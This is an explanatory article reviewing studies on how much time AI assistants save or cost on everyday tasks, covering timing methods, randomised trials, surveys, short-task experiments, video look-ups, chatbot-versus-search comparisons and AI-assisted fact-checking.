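# Which everyday tasks AI assistance speeds up and which it slows down

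## How time with and without AI help is measured

AI assistants make some everyday tasks faster and others slower, because asking for help takes time too. Most people can add 27 and 56 in a few seconds, so opening a chatbot, typing the sum, waiting and reading the reply saves almost no work and can take longer. Writing a one-page summary of a long report can take an hour and a half, and someone can replace most of that work by pasting the report into a chatbot, waiting and checking the summary.

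Unaided time, t_H, is how long a person takes to finish a task without AI. Assisted time, t_A, is how long the same task takes with AI, from the start to a result the person accepts. A speedup means that t_A is shorter than t_H, and a slowdown that it is longer. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, a set of experiments on tasks of under five minutes, divide assisted time into parts:

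t_A = t_P + t_M + t_R

Prompting time, t_P, goes on writing or pasting the request. Waiting time, t_M, is what the AI takes to produce its answer. Reading and checking time, t_R, runs from the answer to the finished task. Together they make up the overhead of using AI. Some invented but plausible figures show how the parts add up:

| Task | t_H | t_P | t_M | t_R | t_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 27 and 56 | 5 s | 8 s | 2 s | 3 s | 13 s |
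| Summarising a long report | 90 min | 2 min | 1 min | 25 min | 28 min |

A smaller companion study in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used time stamps in the chat log to divide the time into prompting, waiting, and reading and checking. Prompting time ran from the chatbot's first message to the person's last prompt, waiting time ran from there to the final response, and reading and checking time was the rest. When a conversation had several rounds, the reading in between therefore counted as prompting, but more than 70% of conversations had only one round. OpenAI's GPT-4o took 2.89 seconds to respond on average. In the main experiments, prompting took 48.7 seconds and dealing with the response took 37.6, so nearly all the overhead was people typing and reading, and a faster model would have saved little time.

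### When the output fails

The equation has no separate term for repair time, which people spend correcting or redoing work because the AI's output was not good enough. A stopwatch record counts this time as part of t_R or as another round of prompting. Repair time is worth recording separately because it can be by far the largest item.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, shows how much checking and redoing a model's work can reduce the time it saves. Experts reported needing 404 minutes on average for a task, while GPT-5, a 2025 model, needed about 4.5, which makes it 90 times as fast. But someone has to review the result, which took graders 109 minutes. Graders preferred the model's work to the human expert's 39% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert redoes the whole task in the other 61% of cases.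 The expected time is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so using the model is only 1.12 times as fast as working without it.

That last assumption is pessimistic, since a rejected draft often needs only a few corrections. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's paper on measuring saved time, therefore computes a range. If repairs took no time, the same workflow would be 3.56 times as fast as the unaided expert. Better models can bring the true figure closer to that ceiling, but they cannot raise the ceiling much while checking takes 109 minutes. Even with instant output, it would be only 3.7. The calculation also leaves out prompting time, because the requests were already written.

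### Where the figures come from

A person can do a task for the first time only once, either with AI or without it. Researchers can therefore measure only one of the two times for each piece of work and must estimate the other from other data.

One way to measure how AI affects the time a task takes is to randomly assign people to work with or without it. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026), 50 product designers and 50 product managers edited an app's design, half of each group with Figma Make, a tool that builds designs from written requests. A moderator stopped the timer only after confirming that the design matched a reference image. Among those who finished, people with the tool took about 20% less time. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally skilled at the start. But the comparison leaves out people who did not finish,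 and the tool may affect who finishes, so the people compared may be less evenly matched. All the authors work for Figma, which sells the tool.

Researchers can also randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Every programmer worked both ways, so differences in skill mattered less, and because they listed the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a task. The work took 19% longer when AI was allowed. A drawback of this design is the small number of people. Lijo calculates that a trial of this size can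 reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would take some 1,350 tasks.

Both designs compare recorded times for work done with and without AI, and random assignment makes the two sets comparable. This gives the average effect of AI on completion time, but not how much time it saved on a particular task or how many tasks it sped up. Lijo finds that in the METR data, AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

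Surveys are cheaper and can cover work that no one could stage in a laboratory. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. To estimate this saving, respondents had to compare a real month with an imagined one. Such estimates may be unreliable, because programmers in the 2025 trial wrongly believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may not resemble the rest. Diaries, in which people note their minutes soon after each task, rely less on memory. Becker and colleagues used such notes, backed by screen recordings. A diary kept by someone who always uses AI contains only assisted times, so the researchers used a coin flip to assign some tasks to be done without it.

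Researchers can also use existing records of people's behaviour. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households. Households that take up ChatGPT probably differ from those that don't, so the study measures how much of each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, a chatbot could have replaced. Households with more of this browsing were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later, and the study uses that difference in place of random assignment. This is weaker than actual random assignment because it assumes that, after adjustment for factors such as income, age and region, the earlier browsing habits affect later behaviour only through ChatGPT. The records cover only home computers, so they leave out phones and everything offline. They also show how many minutes people spent on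 websites but not what they got done there, so the researchers need an economic model to estimate efficiency.

Chat logs also don't record how long a task would have taken without AI. In February, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. METR counted assisted time as the total of all ten-minute windows in which the person typed something, and an AI model estimated unaided time from the transcript. The resulting time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats them as a soft upper bound because the estimates tended to run high and because people give an agent the jobs it does well, including some they would otherwise have skipped.

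### From time saved to output

Cutting the time per task by 20% raises output per hour by 25%, not 20%. A clerk who needs ten minutes for a form completes six an hour, and one who needs eight minutes completes seven and a half. If the time per task falls by a fraction s, output per hour rises by s/(1 − s), so halving the time doubles output. If a task takes 19% longer, output per hour falls by about 16%. A task done "three times as fast" takes 67% less time.

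The gain from AI is harder to calculate once people change what they do. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change. The old day's work now takes six hours, a gain of 33% (8/6). But if the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, and so makes eight code changes a day, the new day's work would take twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50% (12/8). Both figures are correct, and under simplifying assumptions the gain in the value of the work lies between them. The difference between the figures is one reason why surveys and chat logs, which start from the tasks people do now, tend to give bigger numbers than trials.

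### Averages that cancel out

An average across tasks can hide AI's effects, because time saved on some tasks cancels out time lost on others. Yu and colleagues found an average saving of 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but AI sped up six tasks, including summaries, and slowed down five. With more summaries in the set, the same experiment would have shown a speedup.

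The result also depends on how times are combined across tasks. Suppose AI lengthens a ten-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 100-minute task to 80. Averaging the percentage changes, +50% and −20%, gives a 15% slowdown, but total time falls from 110 minutes to 95, a saving of 14%. Lijo prefers the total because it is what a manager would want to know. In the METR trial's data, both methods show a slowdown, 19% for the typical task and 24% in total hours.

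### Chosen and assigned use

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can make AI appear to slow work down even when it saves time, because the users may have been slower to begin with. For example, if AI cuts everyone's writing time by a third, slow writers who need 30 minutes for a letter would finish in 20 with its help. If fast writers need only 15 minutes and don't use AI, the users would take five minutes longer than the non-users, even though AI saved each of them ten.

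In experiments by Yu and colleagues, people assigned to work with AI reported less mental effort than those assigned to work without it, 1.74 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale. But when people could choose, those who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who did not, 2.11 against 1.99. This may be because people turned to the chatbot when they were finding a task hard.

Participants' choices can distort a randomised trial too. When METR (2026) repeated its programming experiment with newer tools, some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Because AI saves the most time on the missing tasks, METR considers its estimate of the speedup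 likely too low. Randomly assigning each programmer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would prevent this selection of tasks, but it would deter even more of the keen users.

"Assigned to AI" also means different things in different studies. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of using AI on a task, because they required the AI group to send at least one prompt every time, even when someone in a hurry would not have. Becker and colleagues let their programmers choose whether to use AI, so their results show the effect of having it available.

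### Quality, effort and attention

People who don't check an AI's work finish sooner, even when the work contains errors, so completion time alone can be misleading. Lijo imagines two analysts writing a brief that takes 90 minutes without AI. One checks the AI's draft against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft without checking it and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors in. Experiments show the same pattern. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content (2026)*, participants answered questions about videos, some with help from an assistant that the researchers had set up to deceive them. On long videos, participants with the deceptive assistant still finished 24.1% sooner than those who had only the video.

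Timed comparisons handle errors in different ways. Yu and colleagues excluded wrong and careless answers, Stewart and colleagues timed the work until the design was right, and Becker and colleagues included the time spent on corrections after another programmer's review. For studies that let errors through, Lijo suggests calculating how much time an error has to take up before it cancels the time saved. He applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% got it right. With GPT-4, they took 30.9 minutes and 70.6% got it right. GPT-4 saved 6.8 minutes per answer but added 13.9 wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 49 minutes.

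The assigned participants in Yu and colleagues' experiments found the work easier with AI, though it took them about as long. They rated effort on the NASA-TLX, a short questionnaire about how demanding, rushed and stressful a task felt. In the companion study, Yu and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.26) between those ratings and completion time. Someone who says that AI "saves time" may be describing a real reduction in effort, even if the task took just as long.

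Finally, a study can measure elapsed time, which runs until the task is done, or attention time, the part of it in which the person is occupied. The two barely differ with a chatbot that replies in three seconds, but they can differ a lot with an AI agent that carries out many steps by itself. In *When Should Users Check? (2025)*, tasks with such an agent took 247 seconds on average, of which confirming the agent's steps took 13%, diagnosing errors 9% and execution 78%. A person free to do something else during execution would have been occupied for less than a minute. Some programmers in METR's second trial worked on unrelated things while their agents ran, and then had trouble saying how long a task had taken them. If an agent needs 40 minutes for a job that takes 20 by hand, but occupies the person for only five of the 40, it adds 20 minutes of elapsed time and reduces attention time by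 15 minutes.

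## Twenty-four tasks that take under five minutes

In their main timed experiment, Yu and colleagues tested small tasks such as adding up a few numbers, finding a synonym or writing a thank-you message. They used twelve types of task, each with an easy and a difficult version. One person might have to name one Olympic medallist and another five, or one might look for the spelling mistake in a single sentence and another in a passage of 134 words. The researchers based the types on Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran's classification of chatbot uses, with three types in each of four categories: seeking information, processing it, carrying out a procedure and creating content.

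The researchers recruited a representative sample of 1,001 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to work alone or with GPT-4o. Each person did about four tasks, a random mix of easy and difficult ones, so each task had roughly 84 people in each group. People in the AI group had a chat window on the task page. The others had no AI, and the page blocked copying and pasting. A hidden timer recorded how long each task took, and after each one people rated how much effort it had taken.

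### A small average saving

People took an average of 93.7 seconds per task alone and 86.2 with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Easy variants took about 17% longer with AI, 70.2 seconds against 60.2. Since half the tasks were easy variants, the overall averages imply that AI cut the time for difficult ones by about 20%, from roughly 127 seconds to 102. In their companion study, Yu and colleagues found a similar saving of 26 seconds on difficult tasks and no reliable difference on easy ones.

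These times leave out wrong and careless answers, which made up 4.74% of the answers people wrote alone and 2.32% of those they wrote with AI. Leaving them out hides a small advantage of the chatbot. If everyone with a rejected answer had needed a second attempt of average length, working alone would have taken another 4.4 seconds per task and working with AI another two, and the average saving would have grown from 7.5 seconds to about ten.

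### Results task by task

The table gives the change in completion time with AI, in seconds. A plus sign means people took longer with AI, and a dash means Yu and colleagues reported no reliable difference. They count five slower tasks but name only four in their text, so one of the dashes stands for a slowdown.

| Category | Easy variant | Change | Difficult variant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
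| Seeking information | Colour from mixing white and black | +35 | Colour from mixing six colours | +41 |
| | Name one Olympic medallist | +31 | Name five | – |
| | One other word for "enjoy" | – | Five other words | −57 |
| Processing information | How to boil an egg, in two sentences | – | Detailed instructions for a salad with a boiled egg | – |
| | Summarise 50 words in a sentence | −23 | Summarise 200 words in a sentence | −37 |
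| | Short trolley problem | – | Longer trolley problem | +22 |
| Carrying out a procedure | Spelling mistake in a sentence | – | Spelling mistake in a longer text | – |
| | Day of the week in two days | – | Month in 15 months | – |
| | Add two numbers | – | Add seven numbers | −31 |
| Creating content | Short thank-you message | – | Thank-you message with specifics | – |
| | One-sentence product review | – | Five-sentence product review | −89 |
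| | Rewrite one sentence | – | Rewrite a paragraph | −81 |

In a trolley problem, participants had to say whether someone should divert a runaway trolley to save the people in its path, and justify their answer.

Almost all of the average saving comes from two tasks, the five-sentence review and the paragraph to rewrite. Together they took 170 seconds less with AI, which accounts for 7.1 of the 7.5 seconds saved per task across all 24 tasks. The other 22 tasks took practically the same time on average with AI as without it.

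AI sped up some tasks and slowed down others within the same category. Three of the four named slowdowns are in information seeking, but so is the third-largest speedup, listing five synonyms. In information processing, both summaries became faster and the longer trolley problem became slower. Listing five synonyms and listing five medallists both require recalling five items, yet AI saved nearly a minute on the synonyms and no reliable amount of time on the medallists. Many people had a particular athlete or sport in mind and used the chatbot to find the name, including someone who remembered only a male diver, probably with brown hair. Typing a description like that takes longer than asking for any five names, which may explain the difference.

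*Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025), a small laboratory study, found a gain similar to the one on synonyms. People who had AI help in a word-guessing game responded faster, by 0.8 of a standard deviation, and guessed more accurately. Finding a word can take a person a long time even when the answer is very short, so AI may still be useful for tasks with short answers.

Difficulty is a better guide than category, since five of the six speedups are on difficult variants. There are exceptions, however. The short summary is an easy task that became faster, and the six-colour question and the longer trolley problem are difficult tasks that became slower. The results for the short summary and the trolley problem were only just significant at the 5% level, and in 24 comparisons about one result would reach that level by chance even if AI had no effect. The slowdown on the six-colour question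 is much less likely to be chance. But the label "difficult" means little for that question, because the answer is still a single word, even though mixing six colours is harder to picture than mixing two.

AI may have made a difference even on tasks marked with a dash. The smallest changes that counted as reliable were 22 and 23 seconds, so with 84 people on each side the experiment would usually have missed a change of 10 or 15 seconds on a single task. The averages suggest that there were such changes. The easy tasks took ten seconds longer on average, or 120 seconds over all twelve. The three with a number in the table account for only about 42 of those seconds, so the other nine must have become about nine seconds slower on average. The same calculation for the difficult variants gives an average saving of about 13 seconds for the five with a dash. Both results are rough, because they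 mix simple averages with estimates from a statistical model.

The uneven slowdowns on easy tasks are harder to explain. Saying what day it will be in two days, or adding 27 and 56, seems about as simple as saying what colour white and black make. Yet AI added 35 seconds to the colour question, while at least one of the other two had no reliable slowdown reported, since only one dash can be the missing slowdown. The wording of the questions may matter, or how sure people felt of their own answers. Some of the gap may also be noise. Each estimate has an error of around 11 seconds, so a true slowdown of 20 seconds could easily show up as 10 on one task and 30 on another.

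### Where the 86 seconds go

The average time consists entirely of 48.7 seconds of prompting and 37.6 seconds of reading and checking, so one of those figures must include the few seconds spent waiting for GPT-4o.

Nearly 49 seconds is a long time to type a question of a dozen words, so people probably spent part of it reading the task. In Yu and colleagues' companion study, the clock started with the chatbot's first message. If that message was a greeting that appeared with the page, prompting time included reading time. Someone working alone has to read the task too, so AI doesn't add that time. The companion study's results fit this explanation, since prompting took 33 seconds longer than dealing with the response on the information-processing tasks, some of which came with an article to read.

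The colour questions better show how much time an unnecessary prompt adds. Most adults know that white and black make grey, so the chatbot could save them almost no thinking, and nearly all of the extra 35 seconds must have gone on the chat. The extra time was 31 seconds for naming one medallist and 41 seconds for mixing six colours. At those rates, three unnecessary questions add more time than AI saves on one five-sentence review.

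Many people did part of the task themselves before asking for help. More than 81% of the conversations had only one round, but even a single prompt could contain much of the work. One person summarized the 50-word story, then pasted in both the story and the summary and asked for comments. Others decided what to do about the trolley and asked only for the reasons. Someone who asked "Is Simone Biles an Olympic medalist?" had already finished the task and wanted to check the answer. In all these cases, the assisted time includes most of the unaided time plus the time spent on the chat.

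In the longer conversations, people followed up on their first request. For the seven-number sum, one person asked for 672 + 328, then added more of the numbers over two further prompts, doing some of the arithmetic alone in between. Someone else got a review of the water bottle that was too long and sent follow-up prompts in capital letters demanding one sentence. In the companion study, people asked the chatbot about its answers, for example why a summary had left out a university's struggles with its AI policy.

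Pasting the question into the chat avoids most of the typing. In the main experiment, people who pasted the task text took 66.2 seconds, while people who wrote their own prompt took 102.0. The average time without AI was 93.7 seconds, so on these figures AI saved time for people who pasted and slowed down people who typed. The comparison adjusts for differences between people and between tasks. But people chose whether to paste, and those who did may also have only glanced at the reply before accepting it. If so, part of the 36-second gap comes from less reading rather than less typing.

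In the companion study, by contrast, 18.5% of the prompts were direct copies of the instructions, and pasting did not significantly shorten the task. It did lower reported effort by 0.14 points on the seven-point scale, whereas the difference in effort in the main experiment was too small to be reliable. The results for time may differ partly because pasting seems to have been more common in the main experiment, which would have made a time difference easier to detect. If 66.2 and 102.0 are close to simple averages, about 44% of the AI-assisted tasks in that experiment must have involved pasting to produce the overall average of 86.2.

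### An answer that was hard to read

The clearest slowdown in either study came from a logic problem that only the companion study included. People read an argument that, since rain and sunshine together produce a rainbow and there is no rainbow, either the rain or the sunshine must be missing. They had to build an argument of the same form about a pot of water on a stove. The solution needs only three sentences: If there is water in the pot and the pot is on the stove, the water gets heated. The water is not getting heated. So either the pot is empty or it is not on the stove.

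GPT-4o tended to give long, hard-to-follow answers to this problem. In one conversation it named the rule of logic, modus tollens, which says that a condition must be false if its consequence is false. It also replaced the statements about the pot with the letters P, Q and R and wrote the argument in symbols. The participant replied that this was "getting a bit abstruse" and asked for something simpler. People with AI took 111 seconds longer on the problem than people without it.

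People seem to have spent most of that time on the reply. They took 114 seconds longer to deal with it than to write the prompt, whereas the two took about equally long across all the companion study's tasks. The slowdown's standard error was 35 seconds, so its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 seconds to three minutes. Even 40 seconds is a serious loss on a task this short.

The logic problem also shows that a chatbot can do a task correctly and still slow a person down. Only correct answers counted here too, so wrong submissions alone don't explain the delay. To use the reply, people had to find the part that answered the question and check that it had the right form. That takes much of the same reasoning as solving the problem, and they also had to deal with unfamiliar notation. A summary is easier to judge for someone who has read the original, and people can compare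 an edited paragraph with the old one line by line.

Only three tasks became reliably faster in the companion study: finding ten other words for "enjoy", summarising a long article and editing a long text. Versions of all three were also among the six tasks that sped up in the main experiment, so their savings are the best supported. The five-sentence review, which had the largest saving in the main experiment, has no counterpart among the three. This is weak evidence against that saving, because the two studies used different sets of tasks and the companion study had fewer people, about 68 per task in each group. If the companion study's other estimates were as imprecise as the one for the logic problem, even a one-minute saving could have gone undetected.

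### Less effort in the same time

AI reduced reported effort on far more tasks than it sped up. In the main experiment, effort fell reliably on 17 of the 24 tasks and time on six, so people found at least eleven tasks easier without finishing them reliably sooner. In the companion study, effort fell on 15 tasks and time on three, so the same was true of at least twelve. The average fall in effort was about 0.6 points in both studies.

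The five-item questionnaire behind the effort score shows that the chatbot reduced mental effort more than the pressure people felt. Ratings of mental demand and of how hard people had to work each fell by nearly one point. Ratings of feeling rushed fell by 0.36 points, and of feeling insecure, irritated or stressed by 0.30. People also rated themselves 0.40 points more successful with AI.

That fits how people spend the time. With AI, a person spends much of a short task typing a request and reading a reply, which is slow but fairly undemanding, instead of trying to remember a name or put a sentence together. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake the lower effort for saved time, which might help explain why they expect AI to save more time than it does.

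The lower effort may sometimes be worth having anyway. Someone at the end of a long day might prefer a less tiring version of a task even if it still takes 90 seconds. But effort scores averaged under 2.5 out of 7 even without AI, so there was little effort to save.

### Compulsory prompts, paid participants and an older model

Everyone in the AI group had to send a prompt, which makes AI look worse than it would for someone who uses it selectively. Using AI only for the six tasks that became reliably faster would have cut the average time from 93.7 seconds to about 80, a saving of 14%. This figure is optimistic, because the six tasks were chosen after the results were known and some of the measured savings are probably too high by luck. Still, it is nearly twice the saving from using AI on every task.

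In a further experiment, 592 people each did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who used it took seven seconds longer than those who did not, close to the ten seconds in the main experiment. This comparison is weaker than one with random assignment, but it suggests that the slowdown affects people who choose to use the chatbot as well as those who are required to.

The participants were also working for pay on tasks that had no consequences for them. Nobody was going to buy the water bottle, so any fluent review would do, and the chatbot could invent one from a single line of instructions. A real customer would have to tell it which bottle they bought, what was wrong with the lid and how it compared with their last one. The difficult thank-you message was closer to this, because it had to include details about the guest and the present, and AI did not reliably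 save time on it. The 89 seconds saved on the review may therefore overstate what AI would save someone reviewing a product they had bought.

The set-up also made AI use quicker than it often is in daily life, because the chat window was on the same page as the task and nobody had to open an app, log in or switch between windows. On a phone, where typing is slower, a prompt would probably take longer, but so would writing the answer without AI. Some participants may already have known the tasks, because 307 of them also took part in a separate experiment where they read task descriptions and predicted completion times. Random assignment should have spread these people over both groups, so this is unlikely to have changed the comparison much.

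GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much more capable, but GPT-4o's limits rarely slowed people down on these tasks. It could already add seven numbers and rewrite a paragraph. A newer model would help most where the reply was long or confusing, as with the logic problem. It wouldn't much reduce the time people spend deciding what to ask and typing it, unless it could see the task on the screen and answer without a written request.

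Newer models don't always reply faster, either. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) describes an online experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025, whose answers took between one and ten seconds to appear. People who were shown the chatbot took significantly longer to finish, and the researchers attributed this to the wait. One group's chatbot gave answers, while another's encouraged people to think the question through. The median times for these two groups were almost identical, at 9 minutes 49 seconds and 9 minutes 48 seconds. Those times cover the whole experiment rather than single tasks, and the delay led people to drop out at different rates, so the groups that finished may not be fully comparable.

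## Looking up and checking facts

People who look up a fact often spend most of their time on material that doesn't contain it, such as the rest of a web page or the first three minutes of a video. An AI assistant can save time by going through that material for them. It doesn't save time this way when the task is to name an Olympic medallist from memory, because there is nothing to read. Anyone who checks the assistant's answer may still have to go through much of the material themselves.

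### Finding an answer in a video

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* recorded how long people took to answer questions and whether they checked. The 917 participants answered 8,253 questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible, such as how many bolts went around the Titan's door. Each of the three rounds had three questions and three videos, and each answer was in only one of the videos. Some people had videos of less than a minute, and others had videos of one to five minutes.

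A control group had only the videos. The others could also choose to question an assistant running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In the last round, the researchers secretly switched the assistant to giving plausible false answers for about half of these participants.

The table shows how much less time people with the assistant took than the control group in the same round. It also shows the share of questions where they only asked the assistant and the share where they asked it and then opened the video.

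| Videos | Round | Time saved | Only asked | Asked, then opened the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 1 | 7.8% | 26% | 10% |
| | 2 | 16.8% | 40% | 10% |
| | 3, helpful assistant | 15.1% | 42% | 9% |
| | 3, false answers | −1.5% | 40% | 18% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 1 | 16.5% | 38% | 14% |
| | 2 | 30.2% | 52% | 14% |
| | 3, helpful assistant | 37.1% | 59% | 11% |
| | 3, false answers | 24.1% | 51% | 19% |

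Most of the time saved seems to come from skipping the videos. The control group watched the passage with the answer for 75% of the questions, compared with about 45% for people with an assistant. Typing a question takes about as long whether the video lasts 50 seconds or four minutes, so people with an assistant saved more time on the long videos.

The savings mostly grew from round to round as people came to rely on the assistant. For 16% of the questions in the first round with short videos, people watched the right passage and then asked the assistant anyway, so they spent time on both. By the third round, that share had fallen to 7% among people with the helpful assistant. Practice alone can't explain the growth, because the control group got faster too.

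When the assistant gave false answers, the time saving on short videos disappeared and people were 1.5% slower, which is practically no difference. The researchers suggest that some people became suspicious and spent time checking. This fits the records, in which people checked about twice as many answers on short videos as they did with the helpful assistant. But the extra checks seem too few to explain the whole change. There were about nine per hundred questions, or one every four rounds. The clips were under a minute long, so watching one every four rounds adds about 15 seconds to a round. Nearly everyone averaged at least five minutes a round, so the gap between the two assistants was probably 50 seconds or more. People may have opened several clips, asked again or hesitated over answers that looked odd, and some of the gap may be chance.

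On long videos, people still saved time with the false assistant, largely because they answered 60% of the questions without watching the relevant passage. Only about a fifth of those answers were right. More than half of all their answers about long videos were wrong, compared with about a quarter in the control group. Their confidence hardly changed, staying at around 4.5 on a five-point scale.

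The assistant could also answer almost at once, because it had processed the videos during a three-minute preparation stage before each round. Someone at home would have to paste in a link and wait. If a round with short videos took five minutes without AI, the 15.1% saving would be about 45 seconds, or 15 seconds per video, which the pasting and waiting could easily use up. The saving on long videos is larger, so a delay is less likely to cancel it out.

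### Chatbots against search engines

Without AI, most people looking for a fact would use a search engine, which is already fast. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from spring 2023 that compared the speed of the two. It asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between two SUVs, five times. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. One group used a search engine built on Bing, and the other used a tool that answered questions with GPT-3.5, then the most advanced model OpenAI offered to outside developers.

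People took 3.4 minutes per choice with the search engine and 1.6 with the AI tool. They sent fewer queries with the AI tool, 1.9 instead of 2.5, which explains a little less than half of the time saved. The rest came from spending less time on each query, about 50 seconds instead of 80. Comparing two cars takes four measurements and two divisions. With the search engine, people had to find the measurements on web pages and do the division themselves, whereas the AI tool could do both in response to one question.

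On the first four choices, both groups were right more than 90% of the time. For the fifth, the researchers picked a car, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong because it mixed up the figures for seats up and seats down. With the search engine, 93% of people still chose correctly, but with the AI tool only 47% did.

Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked only one question on that last choice, and 23 of those 30 accepted a wrong answer. Most of the 23 had pasted in the question unchanged. Pasting was associated with faster work in Yu and colleagues' main experiment, but here it tended to produce the error. All 11 people who sent four or more queries chose correctly, but the tool had given them accurate answers throughout, so they had no mistake to catch. Nobody who received a wrong answer tried to correct it with another query.

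Lijo's method of weighing errors against saved time shows how much this matters. If the AI tool saved 1.8 minutes on the fifth choice too, then with 46 more wrong choices per hundred, it saved time overall only if a wrong choice took less than about four minutes to put right. Anyone who bought the wrong car would lose far more time than that. If the tool made such a mistake on only one comparison in twenty, the limit would rise to about 78 minutes. GPT-3.5 is very old, and current models make fewer mistakes of this kind and can search the web, so the experiment is better evidence of how people treat a wrong answer than of how often they get one.

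*A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with Google in a larger experiment. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions describes the results in *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*. The 1,503 participants picked the best of three smartphones or theme parks by set criteria, and ChatGPT users finished sooner than Google users. They were also more accurate, as 59% of them found the best theme park, compared with 39% of Google users. Only 12% of ChatGPT users visited another website, compared with 73% of Google users, so here too people saved time by not opening the sources.

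#### When the alternative is a menu

A chatbot can be slower than a well-designed search page. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, asked residents of New York and New Jersey to find an event they would like to attend among several thousand in New York City. To make people choose seriously, the researchers gave some of them real tickets to their chosen event. One group used drop-down menus for date and event type and a simple search box. Another could only chat with an AI assistant, and a third had the menus with an AI-powered search box.

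Sessions with only the chat took 26% longer than those in the other two groups, and people ended up with events they valued less. Running the chat on the much newer GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-4.1-mini made no reliable difference.

Choosing "music" and a date from a menu takes a few seconds, and the menu shows what is on offer. People using the chat had to guess, and they often asked for kinds of events that the catalogue didn't contain. They put their effort into writing requests and then tended to take one of the first suggestions instead of going through the list. The lower valuations came mainly from people browsing with no particular event in mind. Those looking for a specific artist, venue or team were as happy with their choice after using the chat as after the menus.

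The SUV and ticket experiments differ in how much reading the AI could replace. Comparing two cars meant reading web pages, but the ticket menus already did most of the sorting. The ticket task also depended on taste, so there was no correct answer to stop at.

#### Summaries above the search results

Many people now get AI answers without asking for them, because Google puts a summary called an AI Overview above some of its results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, studied these summaries with a browser extension that more than 1,000 people installed for two weeks. The extension hid the summaries for one randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked an average of 0.61 ordinary results per search when it was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible.

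That could save some time, but probably not much. Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches, so they prevented roughly one page visit for every ten searches, and people had to read the summary instead. People whose summaries were hidden searched just as often and said information was just as easy to find. Agarwal and Sen's main results concern clicks rather than the time people needed to find an answer, so summaries could still make finding one slightly faster or slower.

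Other click data are harder to interpret. Pew Research Center tracked almost 70,000 Google searches in March 2025, and according to UCLA Anderson Review, people ended their session after 26% of searches with an AI summary and 16% of those without. The summaries may have helped people find answers faster, or those questions may have been easier to answer, since Google doesn't add summaries at random. An ended session is also a loose measure. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which found a similar pattern, counted a session as over if someone left the browser for five seconds.

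### Judging whether a claim is true

AI help made people slower when they had to judge a claim they were given. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid people to judge whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate, such as one saying that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Everyone could research the sentence online. Nine groups also saw some of the output of an AI fact-checker, which searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. A tenth group worked without it.

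All nine forms of help made people spend longer on each sentence. People who saw only the search results took the longest, and their accuracy didn't reliably improve. Only search results with selected quotes added made people reliably more accurate overall, with 73.3% of judgments correct, compared with 67.3% without help.

In the video experiment, the AI's answer can replace watching the video, so a person looking for the number of bolts on a door can write down "four" without opening it. But someone judging the sentence about algae needs a reason to believe or reject it. The fact-checker's quotes and arguments give them more text to read, and they also have to decide whether to trust it. If they then do their own research anyway, the task takes as long as it would have without AI, plus the time spent reading.

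The AI's verdict influenced the people who saw it, although on average they didn't just copy it and move on. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict and reasoning did worse than people without help, even though they had spent more time on the sentence.

The amount of text on the screen doesn't fully explain the slowdown either. One group saw two complete AI arguments, one for each side, which was twice as much text as any other form of help, but people with only search results took longer. The researchers suspect that many people ignored the two arguments because there was so much to read.

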